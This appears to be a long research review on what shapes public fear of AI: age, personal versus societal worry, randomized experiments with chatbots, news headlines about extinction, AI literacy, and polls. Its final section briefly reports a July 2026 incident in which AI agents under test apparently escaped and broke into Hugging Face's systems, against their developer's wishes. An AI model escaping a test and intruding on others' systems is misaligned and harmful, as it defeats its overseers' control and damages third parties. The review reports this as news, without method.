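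Yet working adults under 30 were less worried about their own jobs than those aged 30 to 49 (about 33% and 48% in Annenberg's spring survey). These findings may be compatible, because Annenberg asked about losing a job or hours. A student who works weekends in a café may think that job is safe but fear never getting a first job in accounting.

Jobs can't be the whole explanation, because young adults are more negative about almost all of AI's effects. In the Annenberg surveys, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of people over 65. Only 43% of the younger group were hopeful about medical research, compared with 63% of the older group, though young adults have as much to gain from it as anyone. Their answers look more like general distrust of AI than a conclusion about the job market.

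Young people may also use AI because they feel they have to. Gallup found that 52% of school students thought they would need to know how to use it in further education. If worried students start using chatbots to avoid falling behind, they raise the average level of worry among users. This is selection in the opposite direction, and it could partly hide any calming effect of using AI.

In Britain, by contrast, adults under 35 are far more likely than older people to view AI favourably, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. So neither youth nor heavy use leads to pessimism everywhere. When countries are compared, people in wealthy ones with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future, as Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

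### Why people see more danger for others than for themselves

Workers in EIG's survey were much more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs in general (42%) than to their own career (24%). Every age group in Pew's survey was also more pessimistic about society than about itself. EIG notes that people often rate their own situation more favourably than the economy as a whole.

People can believe that AI threatens jobs and that their own career is safe without wishful thinking. If AI threatens 24 of every 100 careers, all 100 workers can correctly say that it threatens jobs, and 76 can correctly say that their own career is safe. A nurse may be right that AI will replace many translators but not her. It would be harder to explain if most people thought they were safer than average.

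People also base the two judgements on different information. They know from experience that their own work includes tasks such as calming an angry customer or finding a fault in an old boiler. But they learn about other people's work largely from the news, which covers layoffs more than jobs that stay the same.

EIG found that non-users were about twice as likely as users to see a threat, both to jobs in general and to their own careers. In percentage points, the gap was larger for jobs in general (31 points) than for people's own careers (18 points). If direct experience calmed people, use should matter most for worry about one's own career, since chatbots teach their users little about other people's jobs. The larger gap for jobs in general might therefore suggest that users are simply more optimistic people, but it appears only when the difference is measured in percentage points rather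 than as a ratio.

The difference between personal and general worry extends beyond jobs. In May 2026, Elon University surveyed 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 who used chatbots or similar systems. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 42% of users thought AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% thought AI had worsened it. Yet 55% of all adults were not confident that people in general would keep the ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. Among users, 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had reduced it, but 46% of all adults doubted that people would keep their sense of motivation and purpose.

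These answers are harder to reconcile than the ones about jobs. If most users did think as well as before or better, there would be less reason to expect everyone else's thinking to get worse. But users were describing the present, while the public, which includes people who don't use AI, was predicting the future. Users may also misjudge their own thinking. About half said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using AI, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers.

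People may also be unaware of some risks to themselves. Li and colleagues cite research on image generators in which people knew that the technology might put others out of work, but did not know that they themselves could get into legal trouble for copyright infringement. People can therefore worry little about themselves because they are safe, because they have had good experiences with AI, or because they do not know the risks.

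## Experiments that gave people a chatbot and then measured their fear

Comparing users with non-users can't show whether using AI lowers fear, because people choose whether to use it. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by randomly assigning who uses AI.

When people are randomly assigned to get a chatbot or not, the two groups start out about equally fearful. They are also roughly alike in income, optimism, distrust of companies, and traits that nobody measured. If the chatbot group is later less afraid, the difference is due to either the chatbot or chance.

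Random assignment rarely splits fearful people evenly between groups, and the imbalance tends to be larger in small experiments. With a hundred participants, a ten-point gap in fear before anyone has used a chatbot is not unusual. With a thousand, the typical gap is about three points.

Random assignment also can't correct for who agrees to take part. If people who detest AI refuse, researchers can fairly estimate the chatbot's effect only on everyone else. Some people who get the chatbot won't use it, but researchers normally keep them in the chatbot group, since removing them would again let people's own choices determine who is compared.

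Three teams ran experiments of this kind between April and July 2023, within eight months of ChatGPT's launch.

### Less fear of the chatbot, and of AI in medicine

Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) describe the earliest of the three experiments in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. They ran it in April 2023, when many people still had little or no experience of chatbots, so they could study something close to a first meeting. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the original ChatGPT, and the others had none. The researchers then measured fear of the chatbot itself, enjoyment of it and how human it seemed, as well as feelings about AI in medicine, recruitment and government.

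The conversation made people fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more. It also made them more critical and realistic about what the chatbot could do. So people can become less afraid of a machine without becoming more impressed by its abilities.

Fear of AI also fell in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Hope about what AI could do for society did not change. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a first conversation changes "local" feelings about the system a person has just used much more than "global" feelings about AI as a whole.

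This is plausible. Someone who has just had a polite exchange with a chatbot can probably imagine it answering a patient's questions, but has learned almost nothing about what would happen if a government used AI to decide who gets benefits.

But 220 people is a small sample for detecting whether a conversation affects some fears more than others. Suppose it lowers fear of medical AI by eight points and fear of AI in government by five, each with a margin of error of seven. Only the drop for medicine exceeds its margin of error, but the three-point difference between the drops could easily be chance. To show that the conversation affected the two fears differently, researchers have to test that difference directly.

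The result on hope is more relevant to whether fear and appreciation are separate. If they were opposite ends of one attitude, hope should have risen as fear fell. However, the fear that fell most directly was fear of one chatbot, while the hope was about AI's potential for society. A person can become less afraid of a chatbot without becoming more hopeful about what AI will do for society.

### Three work tasks with ChatGPT

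For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran a much larger experiment and asked about bigger fears. Between 19 and 28 July 2023, 1,041 working-age British adults did three writing and reading tasks online. They improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged which of two texts on universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions on a difficult passage adapted from a law school entrance test. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The median completion time was about 28 minutes. To motivate participants, the researchers paid a bonus to the best tenth in each group.

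Afterwards everyone answered the same questions about AI. For each statement, the table shows the share of the group without ChatGPT who agreed, and how much using ChatGPT changed that share. For the two statements about jobs, the share is of people who thought the outcome was likely within five years. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT, in points | Margin of error |
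|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 | ±5.7 |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 | ±6.1 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 | ±5.9 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 | ±6.1 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 | ±4.7 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 | ±3.5 |

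Less than half an hour of work with a chatbot cut the share of people who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity from about 49% to 39%. If ChatGPT had no effect, a difference this large would occur about once in a thousand experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke even though Haslberger and colleagues asked ten such questions. They had also predicted the opposite, registering in advance that people who used ChatGPT would be more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. This makes it less likely that they nudged the analysis towards the result they got.

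However, people's group explained only 1% of the variation in their answers about the threat to humanity, and nearly four in ten ChatGPT users still saw AI as such a threat.

The finding that fear for one's own job did not change is uncertain. The best estimate is that the share of people who expected a machine to replace them fell from 19.1% to 16.4%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about seven percentage points to a rise of two. The estimated fall is a seventh of the original share, compared with a fifth for the threat to humanity. The experiment therefore rules out a large increase in job fear, but it can't show that job fear is harder to reduce than fear for humanity.

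An average can also stay the same because people moved in opposite directions. Among women, the share who feared losing their job for lack of technological skill was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. Among men, it was 8% and 10%. The flat average seems to combine less worried women with slightly more worried men, although Haslberger and colleagues compared several subgroups on many questions, and some differences of this size will appear by chance. Answers about the threat to humanity changed by about the same amount among men and women.

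### Did the chatbot's strengths or its weaknesses reassure people?

Using ChatGPT made people see more benefit in AI and less threat, and the great majority of those who used it rated it as useful or very useful. The experiment can't show that they feared AI less because they found it useful, since it manipulated whether people used ChatGPT, not how useful they found it.

ChatGPT's limitations may instead have reassured people. At the end of the survey, participants wrote about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. One of the three main themes was the limitations of current AI. One participant called systems like ChatGPT extremely limited in their usefulness because they regurgitate scavenged information. Those who had used ChatGPT gave slightly more space to this theme (about 1.4 percentage points) and slightly less to job losses and the need for intervention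 (1.3 points). These shifts are tiny, and Haslberger and colleagues first had to remove 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group that used it. But the shifts are consistent with the more critical view of the chatbot that Schmidt and colleagues found.

These explanations lead to opposite predictions about better chatbots. If usefulness calms people, a more capable chatbot should calm them more. But if people relaxed because the chatbot made mistakes, one that makes few mistakes could frighten them. Someone who watches it handle the law school passage perfectly might conclude that AI is both more useful and more dangerous than they had thought.

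People may also have given more favorable answers because they had just been paid to spend half an hour working with ChatGPT and guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Researchers could ask the same people again a month later to check whether the change lasted.

A ten-point drop in fear from a single session could explain a substantial share of the difference between users and non-users. In Gallup's American survey, daily users of generative AI and people who never use it were 36 points apart. In a British survey, weekly users and people who had never used AI were 30 points apart on whether AI is a risk. However, the three figures come from different questions, and nobody knows whether a second session would lower fear by another ten points or not at all.

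### Expecting to gain while others lose

Most surprisingly, people who had used ChatGPT wanted more help from the state. Support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 from an already high 4.13 on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for a decent living standard for the unemployed also rose, by 0.14 and 0.13, but these changes were only borderline significant. People who had used ChatGPT also placed themselves about a third of a point further left on a political scale from 0 to 10.

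Political scientists usually expect people to want more protection from the state when they feel their own jobs are in danger. In this experiment, people wanted more protection even though they felt no more endangered. Haslberger and colleagues explain this with sociotropic preferences, which are based on how society is doing and not just on one's own prospects. A solicitor who sees ChatGPT tidy up a letter in seconds may look forward to shorter working days and still worry about the office typist. Supporting retraining for the typist is partly an act of kindness, but it is also prudent because widespread unemployment harms even people who keep their jobs.

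This would fit the common pattern of people seeing more danger for others than for themselves. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) summarises the result similarly, saying that people did not see AI as a danger to themselves but thought it might harm others.

But the survey had no question about whether participants expected other people to lose their jobs, so this part of the explanation is an inference. The free-text answers count somewhat against it, since people who had used ChatGPT wrote less about job losses. A simpler explanation for the rise in support for training is that participants had just seen how much a new skill could help them. The question was about training "for everyone who wants to upgrade their skills", which they could favour without being worried about anybody.

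Haslberger and colleagues also did not register the sociotropic account in advance. They developed it as an alternative to the theory that their results contradicted, and they call for further research to test it. Support for training rose by 0.28 points among men but hardly changed among women. Because participants gave their political position only after the tasks, the ChatGPT group may by chance have leaned slightly further left from the start. That would explain some of the group's support for social programmes, but it would not obviously explain why they were less keen on limiting AI.

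An easy, direct test of the sociotropic account would be to ask each participant how likely they are to lose their own job to AI and how likely other people are to lose theirs. If the account is right, using a chatbot should raise the second estimate and leave the first unchanged.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot, then questions about doom

In June 2023, between the other two experiments, the Princeton researchers Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked Americans about the most extreme fears of AI. The title of their paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, uses AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They recruited 402 people aged 18 to 65 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A randomly chosen group talked with a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes and then filled in a survey, while the rest only filled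 in the survey. Replika and Anima are companion chatbots, which people use mostly for friendship rather than work.

*Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were lonely or prone to anxiety had less favourable views of AI's large-scale effects, and people who liked using technology had more favourable ones.

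Talking to the chatbot seems to have made little difference. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by a company that sells AI services, reports that people who had talked to a chatbot were less interested in talking to another, but that their attitudes to AI did not otherwise change significantly. A summary from a seller is weak evidence, and this one gives no figures for the comparison. But it is consistent with the paper's abstract, which reports links between attitudes and personality and no effect of the chat.

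Taken at face value, the averages in the summary also suggest that the sample saw both benefit and harm in AI. On scales from 1 to 7, participants tended to agree that AI could be good for society (5.29) and that it could be bad for society (5.06). They tended to disagree with the statements about doom, such as an AI takeover, averaging 3.40, below the neutral point of 4.

### Why the results on large-scale fear differ

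Haslberger and colleagues found a clear fall in the largest fear they asked about. Guingrich and Graziano apparently found none, and Schmidt and colleagues found none in abstract or speculative areas. The simplest reason is the size of the experiments. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose that using a chatbot truly lowers the share of people who see a serious threat to humanity from 49% to 39%, and that each team had asked this same question of two equal groups:

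| Experiment | Participants | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 | About 91% |
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | 402 | About 54% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 220 | About 33% |

Even if the real effect were this large, there would be a nearly one-in-three chance that both smaller experiments would miss it. Detailed answer scales detect small changes better than a yes-or-no question, which could raise the smaller experiments' chances of detecting the effect to roughly 75% and 50%. But ten points may be an overestimate, because the margin of error extends down to about four points. If the real fall were five points, each of the three experiments would more likely than not have missed it. The results therefore don't clearly contradict one another, and the two null results are poor evidence that using a chatbot doesn't change large-scale fear.

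The questions also differed. "AI poses a serious threat to humanity" could bring to mind mass unemployment, fake news, killer robots or extinction, and about half of the British group without ChatGPT agreed with it. "I worry that AI will take over the world" is almost entirely about loss of control, and most of the Americans disagreed with it, which left them less room to reject it further. Answers to a broad statement may also change more after a pleasant half hour with ChatGPT because they partly reflect a general feeling about AI. Vague dread can fade that quickly, but someone who has thought about machines escaping human control learns nothing relevant from using ChatGPT to correct an email.

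Participants' prior experience with ChatGPT could have affected the results in either direction. All of the British participants had a ChatGPT account, because the survey company could not build the chatbot into the questionnaire at the time. When YouGov looked for participants in April and May 2023, 82% of the 34,211 people it asked had never used ChatGPT, and only 16% had their own account. The final sample was about two-thirds men and four-fifths graduates. Many were still beginners. Although they all had accounts, 23% said they never used ChatGPT, and only 30% used it every week. The results were much the same when frequent users were left out.

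Haslberger and colleagues think complete novices would have reacted more strongly, because some of the surprise had already worn off in their sample. Schmidt and colleagues studied people closer to being novices and found strong effects only on narrower feelings. But people who open an account are presumably more willing than others to be won over. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among account holders, but it doesn't show how the other 84% would have reacted.

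Finally, the experiments differed in how people used the chatbot. Ten minutes of conversation, perhaps with a companion chatbot, gives little evidence of what AI is good for. Using one for three tasks with a bonus at stake shows its usefulness much more clearly. If fear falls because people find AI useful, work should reduce it more than small talk. No experiment has yet randomly assigned people to work or small talk and compared their fear, so this remains a guess.

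### What a single session in 2023 can show

All three experiments used chatbots from the first half of 2023. Far more capable systems have since replaced them, and many can now carry out long tasks on their own instead of answering one question at a time. According to the University of St.Gallen, Haslberger's team expects that people's fear for their own jobs may grow as AI improves and companies use it more widely. The team plans to study whether people will then go back to demanding protection mainly for themselves.

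The change in systems matters most for fear of losing control. A chatbot that only produces text can't do much unless a person copies that text somewhere. Someone who uses a system that can delete files or send messages may see it do something they didn't ask for, and so directly experience a small loss of control. A participant in 2023 could hardly have had that experience.

Reactions to a first session may also be misleading. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's inner workings to make it warm and relationship-seeking for some people and cool and formal for others. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point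 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the warm and cool versions throughout the month.

People's enjoyment of a chatbot changed with repeated use, while their judgement of its usefulness depended much less on its manner. Kirk and colleagues studied attachment and wellbeing, not whether people fear AI less after a month. But if the pleasure of a first conversation fades this quickly, a drop in fear that comes from it may fade too. A drop that comes from finding AI useful might last longer.

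### Newer experiments and longer use

Several newer experiments have measured attitudes to AI, usually as a side question. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* compared people's attitudes before and after one chat with an AI counsellor. Among 55 people who knew the counsellor was an AI, the average on a scale of negative attitudes was 3.00 before the chat and 3.09 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average changed just as little among 55 who believed they were talking to a human. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, five days of friendly conversation left general attitudes unchanged among 52 people.

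Attitudes to a particular use of AI seem easier to change. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a trial of a mental health app, people became more comfortable with AI in mental health care after using the app. This is similar to the fall in fear of medical AI that Schmidt and colleagues found. But comfort increased both with a version that used generative AI and with a simpler one that followed fixed rules. Every group had an app, so the trial can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of time passing or of agreeing to join such a study.

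In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They asked about attitudes to AI, but designed the trial to test effects on loneliness and relationships, and found no overall effect on either. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, the trial would probably have missed even a ten-point fall in fear.

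The longest comparisons come from workplaces, where people's experience of AI may differ greatly from a friendly chat. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a US state's transport department during a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. After using it, fewer were concerned about its accuracy or the privacy of their data. But the share concerned about jobs and skills rose from 20% to 43% among participants whose relationship to Copilot had stayed stable or improved, and from 5% to 48% among those whose relationship to it had worsened.

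These figures suggest that even people who get on well with AI can become more worried about what it will do to their work. They also fit the idea that using AI corrects some fears and creates others. An employee may stop worrying about whether Copilot summarises meetings accurately after checking its summaries, but may notice some months later that they no longer read the minutes themselves. The study's explanation of the rise includes such worries about over-reliance and critical thinking, as well as fear of unemployment.

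However, the study compared the same people before and after they had Copilot, without a randomly chosen group that went without it. News of layoffs elsewhere could have raised their concern over the same months. Taking part in the study may also have led them to think about risks they had never considered.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a trial that could have separated these explanations. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large companies gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 office workers for six months to learn how it changed the time they spent on emails, documents and meetings. If the workers had also answered the British question about a threat to humanity, the trial would probably have detected a difference between the two groups of as little as three or four points.

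But it would have compared Copilot with ordinary office life rather than life without AI, since workers in either group could use ChatGPT. This problem has grown as chatbots have spread, because researchers can no longer easily find a large, representative group of people who have never used one. They could instead pay randomly chosen users to stop for a month and measure any change in their fear of AI.

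## Whether information, warnings and incidents change fear more than use does

People can learn about AI by using a chatbot, but most also follow the news, which covers layoffs, cyberattacks and scientists' warnings that they wouldn't come across while writing an email with ChatGPT. If this information changes people's minds more than their own experience does, worry could rise or fall no matter how many people use AI.

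The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv compared the effects of experience and information in one experiment, published in the British Journal of Political Science. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), the main result was that working for an algorithm hardly changed people's views on AI in government, but reading about AI did.

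### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023 Margalit and Raviv began hiring Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs. They surveyed the workers three times, and 1,502 of the 2,375 invited to take part completed the last survey.

The opening survey covered various social issues, including whether an algorithm should replace a human in government decisions such as where to send police patrols. Margalit and Raviv then offered the workers one of two further jobs, cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating the tone of comments for $3. They described the better-paid job as suitable for people good at seeing the bigger picture, so that workers would want it for the status as well as the money.

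Three days later the workers were told which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff called Daniel or Danielle had chosen them for it. In fact the researchers had assigned everyone at random, and both jobs consisted of the same task. Each worker read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative they were. Seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI for some workers and unfavourable for others, while a comparison group read about the future of fashion. The workers answered questions about AI in government straight after the task.

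Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer invited the workers to an unrelated survey about algorithms in eight government decisions, including parole, food stamps, visas and the placing of street lights. The workers had no obvious reason to connect this survey with the earlier job, so they were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Having an algorithm for a boss made people less satisfied with their assignment, and they put less effort into it. Several complained that an algorithm could not know what they were capable of. But their support for algorithms in government hardly changed. On a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1, the largest estimated change was a rise of 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.015. Workers the algorithm had turned down for the better job were no more opposed to government algorithms than workers it had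 chosen.

Before the experiment in *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), Margalit and Raviv registered two possible effects of experience. Contact with an algorithm might make people more supportive in general, or its effect might depend on how the algorithm treated them. The results supported neither. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since 73% of the workers with an algorithmic boss later remembered an algorithm had assigned them, compared with 10% of those with a human boss.

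### What reading about AI changed

Favourable comments about AI raised support for government algorithms by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale, at least four times the largest estimated effect of the algorithmic boss. This is only about 4% of the scale's length, but the workers had read the comments for just a few minutes, several days earlier.

The effect was larger for some decisions than for others. Workers who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI for parole and restraining orders, which workers opposed most from the start, hardly changed.

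Sceptics became more supportive after reading favourable comments about AI, and people who had been positive about it became less so after reading about its problems, so people did not just accept whatever suited their existing opinion. Criticism had little effect on people who were already sceptical. A cheerful mood can't explain the results, because favourable comments about fashion had no effect, and reading about AI did not change workers' views on unrelated policies such as background checks for gun buyers.

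More than a third of the invited workers dropped out before the last survey, which could distort the comparison if, for example, the people who disliked the comments were the ones who left. Margalit and Raviv checked this by assuming first that the dropouts had not changed their minds, and then that they had kept the views they expressed straight after the task. The main results held under both assumptions.

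### Why personal experience might not affect political views

Political scientists sometimes describe personal experience as "morselized", meaning that people treat each event as separate and don't connect it with politics. A woman whose bank uses an algorithm to refuse her a loan may be furious with the bank without drawing any conclusion about algorithms in parole hearings. She is more likely to make the connection if a newspaper or a politician makes it for her. In early 2023 few politicians were talking about government algorithms, so the workers had little help making such connections.

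Margalit and Raviv consider two other explanations. Workers may have seen the connection but thought their own treatment mattered less than what algorithms would do to society. Or experience may affect only closely related opinions, so a worker rejected by an algorithm might turn against algorithms in government hiring but not in street lighting. Surveying people after an AI system has decided their visa or benefit application would help test the second explanation.

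The information was also more relevant than the experience to whether an algorithm should direct police patrols. One of the unfavourable comments explained how AI can discriminate by race even when its designers remove all mention of race, which is a direct argument against using it this way. Missing out on a $3 job has little bearing on the question. A fairer test would compare reading about biased police algorithms with being stopped by the police because of one. The experiment shows that relevant information can matter more than a barely relevant experience, but it would be a stretch to conclude that information generally matters more.

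Working for an algorithm is also different from using a chatbot. The workers had no control over the algorithm, and only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out. In the British experiment a few months later, half an hour of working with ChatGPT did lower the share of people who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity.

Margalit and Raviv measured support for AI in government, which isn't the opposite of fear. Someone can oppose AI in parole hearings because they think it makes careless mistakes, and someone who expects a future AI to take over the world may be happy for today's software to decide where to put street lights. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that opinions about AI can change, but it provides little evidence about fear of losing control of AI.

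### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether information can affect the largest fears. They showed people news headlines about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. All three took place in the United States, and the second also took place in Britain.

Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only their content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

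Hoes and Gilardi tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If they do, headlines about existential risk should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how these headlines changed people's ratings, compared with seeing no headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

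| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
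| Likelihood of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A few headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Ratings rose by about 6% or 7% of the length of the five-point scale and by 3% of the ten-point one, though the second estimate is less certain.

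Only one result fits the criticism. In May 2024, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would have less impact. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not replicate it. In February, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps any alarming news about AI makes people more willing to believe in other dangers, though the evidence for this was weaker in June.

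People in the experiments also took immediate harms more seriously than existential ones. They thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm and that such harm was less likely, though they expected both kinds to have a similar impact if they happened. Ratings of the two kinds of risk formed separate factors in a factor analysis.

These are ratings of what AI could do, and a person can believe that AI could end humanity without feeling afraid. The capability question was also ambiguous because participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause an outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact. Participants saw the headlines and answered the questions in the same survey, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the effect lasted until the next day.

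Extinction warnings could distract institutions even if they don't distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't settle how such warnings affect research funding and regulators' attention. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which danger to address.

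Warnings may also change beliefs without leading anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that a test of messages on 1,063 people supports this. They work for advocacy groups and similar organisations, which want to know what gets people to act. Their advice doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline may convince a reader that AI could end humanity without making them want to do anything about it.

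### Knowing less, and feeling more awe

These experiments gave people information about AI's effects, and learning how AI works could influence them differently. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it, even though they are more afraid of what it will do to humanity.

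Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as what people actually know about AI, and in most of their studies they measured it with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. Among 234 American undergraduates, lower scorers were more inclined to let a chatbot help with their written assignments. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, lower scorers were more willing to have AI instead of a human do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. A comparison of 27 countries, which used AI-related jobs, courses and online activity as proxies for knowledge, gave a similar result.

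In the most relevant study, 1,000 people took the 17-question test and then rated AI in several ways. The table compares someone who got five fewer answers right with someone who scored higher, on scales from 1 to 7:

| What people rated | Average difference with five fewer right answers |
|---|---|
| Openness to AI products | +0.20 |
| AI seems magical | +0.65 |
| AI inspires awe | +0.70 |
| AI is capable of various tasks | −0.35 |
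| Fear of AI's impact on humanity | +0.45 |

Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may think it needs a sense of humour to tell a good joke. When it tells one anyway, the joke seems like magic, and that awe makes them want to use the chatbot. Someone who knows that the program learned patterns from huge amounts of text finds the joke less astonishing. In 1963 Lee linked awe of computers to unease, but in this account awe attracts people.

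The fear score included worries that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete and make them lose their humanity, so it combined fear of losing control with something close to existential angst. The openness score partly measured appreciation of usefulness, because two of its four statements were that AI makes life easier and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But another statement was that AI will profoundly change the respondent's daily life, which a frightened person could easily agree with.

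People with less knowledge therefore scored higher on both fear and something close to appreciation. When Tully and colleagues took fear and doubts about AI's abilities into account, the link between low knowledge and openness to AI became stronger. This suggests that these people would have been even more open to AI if they had been less afraid and less doubtful.

These differences are small. Test scores explained about 0.5% of the variation in openness in this study and about 1.3% of the variation in fear. In the sample that resembled the US population, they explained about 10% of the variation in people's preference for AI over a human. A separate study of 401 people found that those who knew less reported using AI more often, but mainly for tools such as image generators and website design tools. For text tools such as ChatGPT, the link could be due to chance after accounting for age,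 income and similar traits.

It is harder to establish that people who know less about AI are more open to it because it seems magical to them. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge, magic, awe and openness in the same survey, and people who already like AI may describe it in more glowing terms. Their experiment that varied the tasks provides better evidence. Compared with people who knew more, people with less knowledge were again more willing to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less willing to use it for tasks that don't. This is roughly what we would expect if magic explained their openness, because few people are awed when a machine does arithmetic.

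None of these studies randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so they don't show what a course on it would do. If knowledge did cause the differences, teaching people how AI works would make them somewhat less afraid of it and somewhat less keen on it. Tully and colleagues warn companies about the second effect.

### Polls before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Almost everyone learned of this from the news rather than from personal experience. It was a real example of AI acting against its developer's wishes, so if incidents change people's fear of losing control of AI, polls should have shown a change.

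To show this, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the news. The closest comparisons are these:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers) | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% (August 2026) |
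| Concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

None of these polls can show what effect the break-in had. Quinnipiac University had the shortest gap between surveys and found almost no change, but its question was about daily life, which an attack on a technology company doesn't affect for most people. Its question about a threat to human survival would have been more suitable, but Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for it. The rise YouGov found among liberals could have happened at any time in three years, and YouGov had already recorded growing concern about human extinction during 2025, well before the break-in.

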